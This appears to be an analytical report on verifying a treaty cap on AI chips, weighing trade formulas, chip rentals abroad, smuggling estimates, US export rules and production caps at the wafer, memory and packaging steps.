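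During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions a limit on chips or compute.

Specialists interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for reporting incidents, but not a comprehensive AI agreement. One of them, Paul Triolo, said each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the US-China relationship could support.

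In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue should also help the two countries exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be or when negotiations would take place. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but this wasn't in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

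Neither government has announced a limit on chip production, installed chips or compute use, and there is no public sign that they discussed one. Reporters don't seem to have covered any separate session of the AI dialogue in November. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

Chips have come up mainly as a trade dispute. On 16 November, three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The United States already restricted sales of advanced chips to China, though it allowed some under licence. These rules control which chips China can buy or rent. They don't limit how many chips American companies can buy or use, or how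 many China can make.

After the summit, Trump said he wanted China to receive only "older chips" and would accept selling it none, but added that China would then "make them themselves". The ozone negotiators had a similar concern when they let producers exceed their limits to supply developing countries.

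## Would production plus imports minus exports work for AI chips?

For chips that companies make openly and traders declare at the border, the formula works. Suppose the world has three countries. In one year, A makes 10 million AI chips and exports 9 million, 8 million of them to B and 1 million to C. B makes none and sends 1 million of its imports on to C. C makes 1 million itself. In millions of chips, the formula gives:

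| Country | Made | Imported | Exported | Calculated consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| World | 11 | 10 | 10 | 11 |

A million chips travel from A to C through B and appear twice in the import column. B's exports cancel out its imports of these chips, so the last column counts every chip once.

Now suppose that data centres in B rent 2 million of their new chips to firms in C over the internet. No chip crosses a border, so B's consumption stays at 7 million and C's at 3 million. But firms in C can use 5 million new chips, leaving only 5 million for firms in B.

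Smuggling can also leave the figures unchanged. If traders smuggle another million chips from B to C and neither customs service records them, the reports still show 7 million chips in B and 3 million in C, when the true figures are 6 million and 4 million. The reported world total still equals production. If C's customs officers record the shipment and B's don't, total consumption comes to 12 million, a million more than the world made. Comparing total consumption with production can therefore reveal shipments that only one country records, but not those that both miss.

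### The route from Taiwan to a data centre

Real chips and their parts cross more borders than these invented ones. South Korean memory goes to TSMC in Taiwan, and companies put the finished chips into servers in Taiwan, Mexico and elsewhere.

According to S&P Global (2026), Mexico imported $28.4 billion of computer servers from Taiwan in the first half of 2026, compared with $15.1 billion in all of 2025. Many of these servers presumably go on to the United States. In *Trade in AI-Related Products*, the economist Michael Waugh finds that Taiwan and Mexico together account for about half of American trade in goods for building and running AI infrastructure. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Much more than microchips*, Mexico is as important a source of these imports as Taiwan.

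Suppose TSMC packages 1 million chips, a Taiwanese company sends them to Mexico in half-built servers, and a Mexican factory finishes the servers and sells them to American data centres. Adding up each country's imports would give 2 million chips. The formula correctly gives zero for Taiwan and Mexico and 1 million for the United States.

Timing could distort the figures, though. If the servers are still in the Mexican factory on 31 December, Mexico's consumption is 1 million that year and minus 1 million the next. A treaty would need some allowance for goods in transit, or a late delivery could put Mexico over its limit.

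The treaty would also have to count only one item in the supply chain. If it counted memory stacks and finished chips in the same total, the memory would count toward South Korea's production and again toward Taiwan's as part of the finished chip.

American rules also route some chips through the United States. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began reviewing licence applications for sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. The chips must be shipped from the United States after an independent laboratory there has tested samples. Applications to send the same chips to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). An H200 made in Taiwan and sold to China under these rules therefore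 counts as an American import and then as an American export. The two cancel out in the formula, so the chip adds only to China's consumption.

The ozone treaty counts the CFCs in a refrigerator toward the country that made the refrigerator. If an AI treaty treated chips in servers the same way, the chips would count toward the country where the servers were built. Taiwan and Mexico would appear to be very large consumers of AI chips, while American data centres would appear to receive very few. To avoid this, the treaty would have to count the chips inside traded servers, so customs officers would need to know how many each server held.

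Ordinary trade statistics already have this problem. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, covers chips of every kind. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and makes roughly a tenth, so it should import around 15% of world output. But in 2023 it reported only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total. Most of the missing chips presumably arrived inside phones, computers and servers.

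The AEI report also notes that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs areas, so a chip shipped from one to the other counts as an export and inflates the world total of about $800 billion.

### What customs codes leave out

Customs officers classify goods by international product codes, none of which is specific to AI chips. World Trade Atlas, a site that maps trade data, warns that the codes it uses can't separate AI accelerators from ordinary chips and PCs. The broadest categories are even less informative. Taiwan's exports to the United States rose from $111.3 billion in 2024 to $198.2 billion in 2025, and Tom's Hardware looked for AI servers in the figures under product code 84, which also covers PCs and nuclear reactors.

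Waugh used a language model to pick out AI-related goods from the much finer ten-digit codes in American data. He found that they made up 23% of US imports in 2025. His category is useful for studying the trade deficit, but it includes everything that goes into building and running AI infrastructure, so it can't be used to count chips.

Trade statistics also record value more reliably than computing power. Converting Mexico's $28.4 billion of servers into a number of chips requires guessing the share spent on AI servers and the price per chip. If half the money went on AI servers at $40,000 per chip, Mexico received about 355,000 chips. If the share was 90% and the price was $30,000, it received about 850,000. Customs forms may give the number of servers, but some servers hold eight accelerators and others hold none.

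A treaty could fix much of this by creating its own codes and requiring exporters to declare the number and model of chips in each shipment. There is some precedent for defining goods this way. In January 2026 the United States put a 25% duty on certain imports of advanced chips and products made with them, and Covington notes that the order identifies the chips by their performance.

Researchers can already make rough estimates. Epoch AI's chip imports database combines customs records with domestic production figures, making it the closest available estimate of calculated consumption for AI chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips. Figures for China are especially uncertain. Federal Reserve (2026) staff treat their data on Chinese computing systems as a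 lower bound because the data cover only verified systems and much of China's infrastructure is opaque.

If a treaty cut every country's past consumption by the same percentage, as the ozone treaty did, the United States (72%) would keep an allowance about seven times China's (10%). China would have an obvious reason to demand another way of dividing the total during negotiations.

### Location, owner or user

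The three-country example assigned chips to the country where they were. A treaty could also assign them to the owner's country or the user's. Suppose an American company owns a chip in Malaysia and rents it to a Chinese firm:

| Assign the chip by | Country it counts against | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Malaysia | Factory output and customs declarations |
| Owner | United States | Sales records and company ownership |
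| User | China | Identities of cloud customers and the amounts they rent |

American export controls have used all of these tests. The October 2022 controls restricted advanced chips going to China. In October 2023 BIS extended them to chips going to other countries for companies headquartered in China. After that, a Chinese company could no longer avoid the rules by buying chips for its own data centre in Malaysia, but it could apparently still rent someone else's. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips as companies built data centres there to serve Chinese customers.

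In March 2025, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia chips there, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to take the finished models home. Customs records of AI chip imports and exports would not have captured either trip, because the engineers were carrying data and models rather than chips.

The remote-access rule that BIS issued in November 2026 requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives Chinese companies more than a small amount of computing power. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the threshold at about 760 H100s. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule counts linked data centres together and covers access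 through intermediaries. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese firms. BIS maintains that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, which surprised many of the companies doing it.

ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad made up about a fifth of China's computing supply in November 2026, though it calls its current numbers illustrative, and its April estimate was more than a third. If a fifth is right, counting chips by user instead of by location would give China 25% more computing power. Among the large clusters suitable for training the most advanced models, ChinaTalk puts the rented share at a third, or roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. About 94% of the overseas capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants is in three data centres in Johor, Malaysia. Under the ozone formula, all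 the capacity in Johor would count as Malaysian consumption.

A treaty could amend the formula to add chips rented from abroad and subtract chips rented out. In the three-country example, B and C would then have 5 million each, and the total would still be 11 million. But customers can rent chips by the hour and through other companies, so governments would have to rely on cloud providers' records. They would also have to agree on which rentals to count. According to ChinaTalk, the American rule exempts chips used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank videos, and doesn't cover a Chinese firm that rents chips in Virginia.

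Assigning chips to their owners would be simpler, because the five American companies that own 71% of the world's AI computing power would all count towards the American total, wherever their data centres were. Including xAI and other American owners, the American share by ownership is probably higher than the 72% located in the United States according to Epoch AI's customs estimate, though the two estimates cover slightly different periods.

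However, chip ownership is a poor guide to who trains advanced models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it owned very few of them. A government could also have its companies rent chips instead of buying them, so that the chips count toward another country's cap.

Even without renting, a chip can count towards one country by ownership and another by location. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Counted by location, these would have been Southeast Asian chips. American rules treat them as Chinese, and BIS returned the applications without acting on them, according to ChinaTalk.

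Under the draft treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It*, countries outside the treaty couldn't buy chips from members, but they could rent chips located in member countries, where inspectors would monitor their use. According to the draft's notes, members could ban these rentals too if necessary. Allowing monitored rentals works for a treaty that limits training runs. If a treaty instead gave each country a share of the world's chips, inspectors would also have to decide which country's share each rental counted against.

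### How many chips are smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. It includes only chips that physically entered China, not those rented abroad.

Epoch AI's researchers combined two estimates. One started with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say disappeared from legitimate trade, about 157,000 chips or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers reduced this figure to allow for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling. This gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents.

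The other estimate was based on sellers in China, where selling these chips isn't illegal. The researchers multiplied the likely number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each might sell in a year. For 2024 they assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, based on reporters' interviews and online listings. They then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own smuggling and reached 700,000 chips.

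Two cases account for almost nine-tenths of the computing power in the list of allegations. In the larger case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was redirecting them to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to reporting cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. About 50,000 are unaccounted for, but nobody has shown that they all went to China. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations in the list.

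The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators find between 10% and 80% of smuggled chips, with a central guess of 25% based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. If they have found 200,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the true total is 250,000 at an 80% detection rate and 2 million at 10%.

Other estimates are lower but overlap with Epoch AI's. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, put the number for 2024 at around 140,000 chips but said it could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, which CNAS (2025) describes as an extrapolation from known cases. ChinaTalk extended that work to 2025 and reached a two-year total of 452,000 H100-equivalents. The overlap is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI adapted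 the CNAS method for counting sellers.

Trade records provide a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, which would be about 100,000 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. Some of the gap could come from differences in how the two countries value goods or record shipments in transit.

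This comparison is possible only because Chinese customs officers recorded shipments that Malaysian officers didn't. China has had little reason to hide such imports, since the smugglers were breaking American law. Under a treaty that limited China's consumption, every recorded import would use up part of its allowance. People at both ends of a smuggling route would have a reason to keep the shipment out of the records, so the two countries' figures would match despite the smuggling.

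Tracing individual shipments finds far fewer chips. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth $13.4 million, equivalent to about 450 chips at $30,000 each. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the volume, because it counted only chips that documents named explicitly. A registry that tracked each chip after its sale could help, because inspectors could look for a missing chip without first finding its customs record.

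### American limits on chip exports

The United States has written numerical limits on chip exports into two sets of rules. One of them, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, gave most countries an allocation of computing power. A group of favoured countries had no such limit, while applications for China and other countries under US arms embargoes faced a presumption of denial. According to a National Law Review article, each country with an allocation could receive chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. Beyond that amount, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would presumptively refuse further licences.

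TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100 at 8 bits, this is about 2,000 × 8 = 16,000. The allocation was therefore worth

790,000,000 ÷ 16,000 ≈ 49,000 H100s.

A government that made security commitments to the United States could receive up to twice as much, according to Mondaq's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*.

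This three-year limit on imports differed from the ozone formula. It didn't count chips that a country made for itself. Exports and re-exports counted from 1 January 2025, so chips already in the country didn't use up the allocation. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that chips for approved data-centre companies didn't count against the country's allocation either. A country that had reached its limit could therefore still receive more chips if an approved company built a data centre there. BIS planned to publish a running total for each country.

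The allocations were never really tested, because in May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) reports. BIS formally repealed the rule only in November 2026, through its remote-access rule, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). The new rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of smuggling. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

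The other limit is in the H200 rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which requires an exporter to certify that total shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed 50% of the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States. If American customers have received 800,000 H200s, China and Macau can receive up to 400,000. If American customers then receive another 200,000, the limit rises to 500,000. It would stop rising if they switched to newer chips.

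To get a licence, exporters must meet the limit and also show that sales to China won't delay American orders or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. IFP, a think tank, points out that the rule doesn't explain how to judge this.

The 50% condition took effect on 15 January 2026 and appears to remain in force. It requires only shipment figures for one product and two destinations, which an exporter can take from its own sales records. But it doesn't limit China's consumption as the ozone treaty would define it, because China could import the maximum number of H200s and still make as many Huawei chips as its factories can produce.

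## Which manufacturing step should a production cap count?

A production cap needs a rule for when a chip counts as made. The treaty could count silicon wafers, the dies cut from them, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), packages or completed chips. Completed chips are the best choice because inspectors can count them without estimating how much a factory wastes, and because the cap then doesn't affect phones. But inspectors would also need records from the earlier steps, since otherwise a factory could finish some chips without declaring them.

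| Step | Main producers | Share used for AI chips in 2025 | What inspectors would count | Ways around the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic wafers | TSMC, with about 90% of the most advanced output | 10–12% | Wafers leaving the factory | Better yields, wafers taken from phones, older processes |
| Finished dies | The same factories | Perhaps 1% by number | Dies that pass testing | Under-reported yields |
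| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | About 90% by value | Stacks or gigabytes | Stockpiles, chips with little or no HBM |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 90% | Packages started or finished | Other packaging companies |
| Completed chips | 20 or more designers, using a few factories | All | Chips that pass the final test | AI chips labelled as something else |

### How much of each component goes to AI

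Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), measured by value. They used only about 12% of the most advanced logic wafers (the 3 nm and 5 nm generations), which hold processor dies. These figures exclude other AI chip designers, such as Huawei and Microsoft, so AI's true share of each component is somewhat higher.

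Epoch AI started with its estimates of how many chips each company sold and added the chips and parts in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. It used die sizes, memory capacities and yields (the share of items that work) to calculate how many wafers, packages and gigabytes of memory those chips had required, then divided each total by the world's supply.

The supply figures vary in quality. The researchers divided TSMC's published revenue from each generation of wafers by estimated wafer prices, then scaled up the result to include other manufacturers, which gave 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers. For HBM, they relied on Micron's statements that the whole market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so they took analysts' year-end figures and assumed steady growth in between, which gave 580,000 to 625,000 packaging wafers.

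Epoch AI later revised the designers' shares to about 10% of logic wafers, 87% of packaging and 90% of HBM. Its estimates are close to some independent ones. It estimates that AMD used 55,000 packaging wafers in 2025, for example, and JP Morgan estimates 52,000. The gap is wider for Google's chips, at 81,000 against JP Morgan's 96,000, though JP Morgan may have included other companies' chips. Treaty inspectors could get better figures by counting inside the factories.

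The annual shares also hide large changes during the two years that Epoch AI covers. The four designers' share of packaging capacity fell from 98% in the last quarter of 2024 to 84% a year later, after TSMC expanded. Over the same year, their share of HBM rose from about two-thirds to 97%. The main bottleneck shifted from packaging to memory. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) projects that the memory shortage will last through 2027.

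### Phones under a wafer cap

A cap on all advanced wafers would mostly restrict products unrelated to AI. Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3 nm wafers than the four AI chip designers combined, according to Epoch AI. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about 3.8 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which the four designers used roughly 380,000.

If a treaty cut the total by half, to 1.9 million wafers, and every customer lost half its supply, AI companies would lose 190,000 wafers, while makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment would lose 1.7 million.

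AI companies probably wouldn't lose half their wafers, though, because they could outbid everyone else. A wafer costs about $17,000 and yields roughly 15 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which would sell for $450,000 at $30,000 each. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies make up only about 13% of the cost of an AI chip's components, so Nvidia could pay double for wafers without much effect on its total costs. Under the halved cap, AI companies could even double their use to 760,000 wafers if phone makers gave up enough of theirs.

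A treaty could avoid this by counting only wafers that carry AI chips. The ozone treaty made a similar exception for chemicals used as feedstock. A factory prints a specific design on each wafer, so its managers know which product each one is for, but inspectors would have to confirm that the exempt wafers held phone processors. This check will probably become more important, since Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, moves to the 3 nm process that Apple uses.

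Counting all dies would be even worse. A wafer of 100 mm² phone processors holds around 600 dies, about ten times as many as a wafer of large AI dies. If all non-AI wafers held dies that small, AI dies would make up only about 1% of the world's advanced dies.

### From one wafer to finished chips

The B200 shows how many chips a wafer cap would actually permit. Each one contains two dies of about 800 mm², according to Epoch AI. The outer 3 mm of a 300 mm wafer is unusable, which leaves a diameter of 294 mm. A common approximation gives the number of whole dies that fit:

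**dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)**

Here d is the wafer's usable diameter and A is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For the B200, this gives 84.9 − 23.1 ≈ 62 dies.

Many of them don't work. Epoch AI puts the die yield between 40% and 70%, with 60% as its central value. At 60%, the wafer gives about 37 good dies, enough for 18.6 packages. Packaging then fails some of the time too, and the dies and memory inside a failed package can't be recovered. Epoch AI gives a range of 65% to 95% for the packaging yield. At the midpoint, 80%, the wafer ends up as

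62 × 0.6 ÷ 2 × 0.8 ≈ 15 B200s.

Different yields within Epoch AI's ranges change the answer a lot:

| Die yield | Packaging yield | Good dies per wafer | B200s per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 65% | 25 | 8 |
| 40% | 80% | 25 | 10 |
| 60% | 80% | 37 | 15 |
| 70% | 80% | 43 | 17 |
| 70% | 95% | 43 | 21 |

A cap of 100,000 wafers could therefore allow anywhere from 800,000 to 2.1 million B200s. Manufacturers usually get better yields as they gain experience with a design, so the number of chips could grow every year under a constant cap. Improving die yield from 60% to 70% produces a sixth more chips from the same number of wafers.

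Uncertain yields also give a factory room to cheat. A factory that makes 100,000 wafers with a true die yield of 70% but reports 60% could hide 620,000 good dies among the supposed rejects, enough for about 250,000 finished B200s. Inspectors could prevent this by watching the tests and the destruction of failed dies, but they would then be counting dies as well as wafers.

If the treaty counts completed chips, the yield no longer affects the cap, but it still helps inspectors check the count. At the central yields, 100,000 wafers provide dies for 1.86 million packages. Each B200 holds 192 GB of HBM, or eight stacks of 24 GB, so the factory needs about 14.9 million stacks. It should finish about 1.49 million chips and scrap 370,000 packages. If it declares only 1.3 million chips, inspectors can ask to see the additional 190,000 packages that would have to have failed.

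*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, rates this kind of inspection as highly feasible and estimates that it could be ready in under a year. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. That assessment seems reasonable for a factory whose government cooperates. But nobody has yet tried such an inspection at an AI chip factory for a treaty, and TSMC would worry about exposing its customers' designs.

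Another drawback of counting completed chips is that somebody must decide which ones are AI chips. A designer could change a chip slightly and call it a graphics card, so the treaty would need a technical definition based on speed, memory and connections to other chips, and a way to update it. The count should be in H100-equivalents, for the reasons given earlier.

### The months between wafer and shipment

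Epoch AI's original estimate assumed that a factory makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and that packaging happens about 8 weeks before. These typical durations come from industry sources and vary between products. Epoch AI's revised method counts from when the wafer is finished and uses 10 weeks for logic, while another version used 12.

The step a cap counts determines how many chips a company can still finish after the cap takes effect. Suppose a company ships 100,000 chips a week and the treaty bans new production from 1 January. If the ban covers only wafers, the company can keep shipping for about 16 weeks using dies it has already made, or 1.6 million chips. If the ban covers packaging, the company can ship for about eight weeks, or 800,000 chips. If the treaty counts chips when they pass the final test, the company can't legally finish any more.

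The lags also complicate annual counts. A chip sold in February may contain a die made in October and memory bought in November. If one country counted dies and another counted chip sales, they would put that chip in different years, so a treaty should require every country to count at the same step.

### Stockpiles

Companies that expect a cap would have a reason to stockpile parts beforehand. Chinese companies did this before American restrictions on HBM took effect at the end of December 2024. Samsung sent them around 7 million HBM stacks that month, according to an estimate cited by Epoch AI. Huawei's Ascend 910B chip uses four stacks, so that month's deliveries could have supplied about 1.75 million chips.

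An HBM cap that began in January 2025 would have missed all of this memory. A cap on completed chips would have counted each processor when a factory used the memory to build it. The same is true of spare logic dies, which can't run a model until somebody packages them.

American companies hold large stocks even without a treaty. In January 2026 Nvidia's inventory was worth $21.4 billion at cost, including $3.8 billion of raw materials and $8.8 billion of unfinished products. Epoch AI assumes that about three-quarters of the inventory belongs to Nvidia's AI chip business and that half of that business's raw materials are HBM. At $15 per gigabyte, that HBM is enough for about 330,000 B300s.

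Nvidia also had around 700,000 finished H200s in stock at the end of 2025, according to a news report that Epoch AI cites. A production cap at any step would not count these chips. Governments would need to declare existing chips and parts when the treaty started, or nobody could tell later whether an H200 came from old stock or an undeclared production line.

### Other packaging and other memory

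If a treaty limited only TSMC's CoWoS packaging, chip designers could turn to Intel, Amkor or ASE, which have their own ways of joining processors and memory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that no rival currently has comparable scale or yields, but a tight cap would make customers willing to pay for one to expand. The treaty would therefore have to define advanced packaging by what it does and cover every company that provides it.

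Companies can also expand packaging capacity quickly, evidently faster than they can build the most advanced wafer factories. According to analysts' figures collected by Epoch AI, TSMC could package 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later, and analysts expected it to reach 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026.

A memory cap would encourage designers to use less memory per chip. A B300 has 288 GB and an H100 has 80 GB, so a cap of 288 million GB would allow 1 million B300s or 3.6 million H100s. A B300 performs somewhat more than twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so the H100s would provide more total computing speed, though they would be worse at running very large models.

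Some AI chips need no HBM. Groq's original processors store data in memory on the die, and Cerebras makes almost a whole wafer into one processor with its own memory. Graphics cards use a cheaper kind of memory that many more products use. These alternatives have had a small share of the market, but memory has become expensive enough to make them more attractive. Epoch AI estimates that HBM rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. A cap would presumably raise the price of HBM further.

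A cap on completed chips would cover Groq's and Cerebras's processors if it defined chips by performance. These processors contain no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for inspectors to count, so wafer records would be the useful cross-check.

### Chinese production

Epoch AI counts 3 nm and 5 nm wafers as advanced in its estimate, but SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, makes most of Huawei's AI processors on 7 nm-class lines. A treaty that used the same definition would leave out most Chinese AI chips.

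SMIC is a single company with limited capacity, so inspectors at its factories could count wafers for many chip designers at once. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) describes SMIC as China's only 7nm-class foundry and reports that it used 93.7% of its company-wide capacity in the second quarter of 2026. By July, fifteen Chinese chip designers were competing for its 7nm lines, according to *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026).

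This may become more complicated if China expands its production of advanced chips. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers of 7 nm or better and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. The article doesn't give a period, but the industry normally counts wafers per month. If these are monthly figures, China's output in early 2026 was below 240,000 wafers a year, equivalent to about 6% of the world's 3 nm and 5 nm output in 2025, and its target would be 1.2 million a year. Hua Hong and several companies linked to Huawei also want to make these chips, which would give inspectors more factories to visit.

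Outsiders can't use SMIC's revenue to estimate how many AI wafers it makes, as they can with TSMC. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Its co-chief executive credited "AI-related" demand, but his examples were power-management, specialty memory and controller chips, so the record quarter could include many more Huawei processors or hardly any.

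Memory is probably the tighter limit on Chinese AI chips. The United States bars Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron from selling HBM to China, and no Chinese company could make it in volume by late November 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026*. The leading candidate is CXMT, which makes ordinary memory at three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month. It had hoped to mass-produce HBM3, an older type of HBM, in the first half of 2026. In April it was still ordering only enough materials for samples, according to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*.

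CXMT has since moved to trial production of the newer HBM3E. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head and the AI chip company Cambricon are testing it and could use it in products in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory*. Hess (2026), in *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market*, reports yields of only 20% to 30%, so a million stacks started would produce 200,000 to 300,000 working ones. An inspector who estimated output from the number of stacks started, assuming a 20% yield when the true figure was 30%, would miss a third of the output. A memory cap would therefore have to count finished stacks.

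Huawei also sells chips with HBM of its own design and doesn't disclose who makes it. Tom's Hardware notes that Huawei has no memory factory. A treaty that named only the three established suppliers would miss this memory. Huawei's supplier would be easier to find if the treaty started with completed chips and required Huawei to document where each memory stack came from.

Chinese production could still be counted despite these gaps. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China's domestic industry is growing, but consider it quite feasible to monitor existing factories. Their argument depends on China accepting inspectors, because TSMC's published accounts and American export records would reveal far less about Chinese chips that never leave the country.

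### Capping the machines instead

Governments could also limit the machines that make chips, further up the supply chain. Lithography machines print circuits on wafers, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced dies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists restrictions on EUV machines and limits on materials such as silicon wafers among its options. ASML's delivery records would be much easier to audit than shipments of millions of chips.

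Limiting chipmaking machines has a longer-lasting effect than limiting chips, because an AI chip is useful for a few years but a factory can produce new ones for many more. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join an agreement, build up its factories and then leave, so their draft is stricter about sales of equipment than sales of chips.

But a cap on machines limits only factories' capacity, so production of AI chips could still rise sharply under it. Suppose a country has enough EUV machines to make 100,000 wafers a year, runs them at 80% of capacity and uses 10% of the wafers for AI. It makes 8,000 AI wafers a year. If it ran the machines at full capacity and used every wafer for AI, it could increase that number more than twelvefold without buying more machines. A shortage of HBM or packaging would probably limit the increase first, but the machine cap would not.

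Tight limits on machines would also hurt phone makers, as a general wafer cap would. SK Hynix uses EUV machines to make memory, and customers have reportedly offered to pay for some of the machines, according to Epoch AI. China's AI chips would be largely unaffected, because SMIC makes its 7 nm-class chips with older lithography machines and CXMT has no EUV machines either. To limit China's AI chips, a machine cap would have to cover this older equipment, which also makes chips for cars and household appliances.

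Equipment controls would work best as a supplement that slows the construction of new factories. A treaty could also close some factories. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests checking closures with satellite images and electricity data. Confirming that a factory is off is much easier than telling from outside whether a working factory is making 8,000 AI wafers or 80,000.

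### Could someone build a secret factory?

All of these counts would fail if a country could make AI chips at a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a factory for frontier AI chips is too large and complex to build covertly today, and they expect this to remain true for the next few years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also describes a hidden supply chain as very difficult to build, and suggests that rewards for whistleblowers might be enough to expose one.

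The evidence for this is mostly indirect. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and a secret factory would also need specialist materials, engineers, spare parts and large amounts of electricity. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that any country would find it extremely difficult and expensive to build the whole supply chain, even openly. Koopmanschap and Barten don't test their claim against a real attempt to hide a factory.

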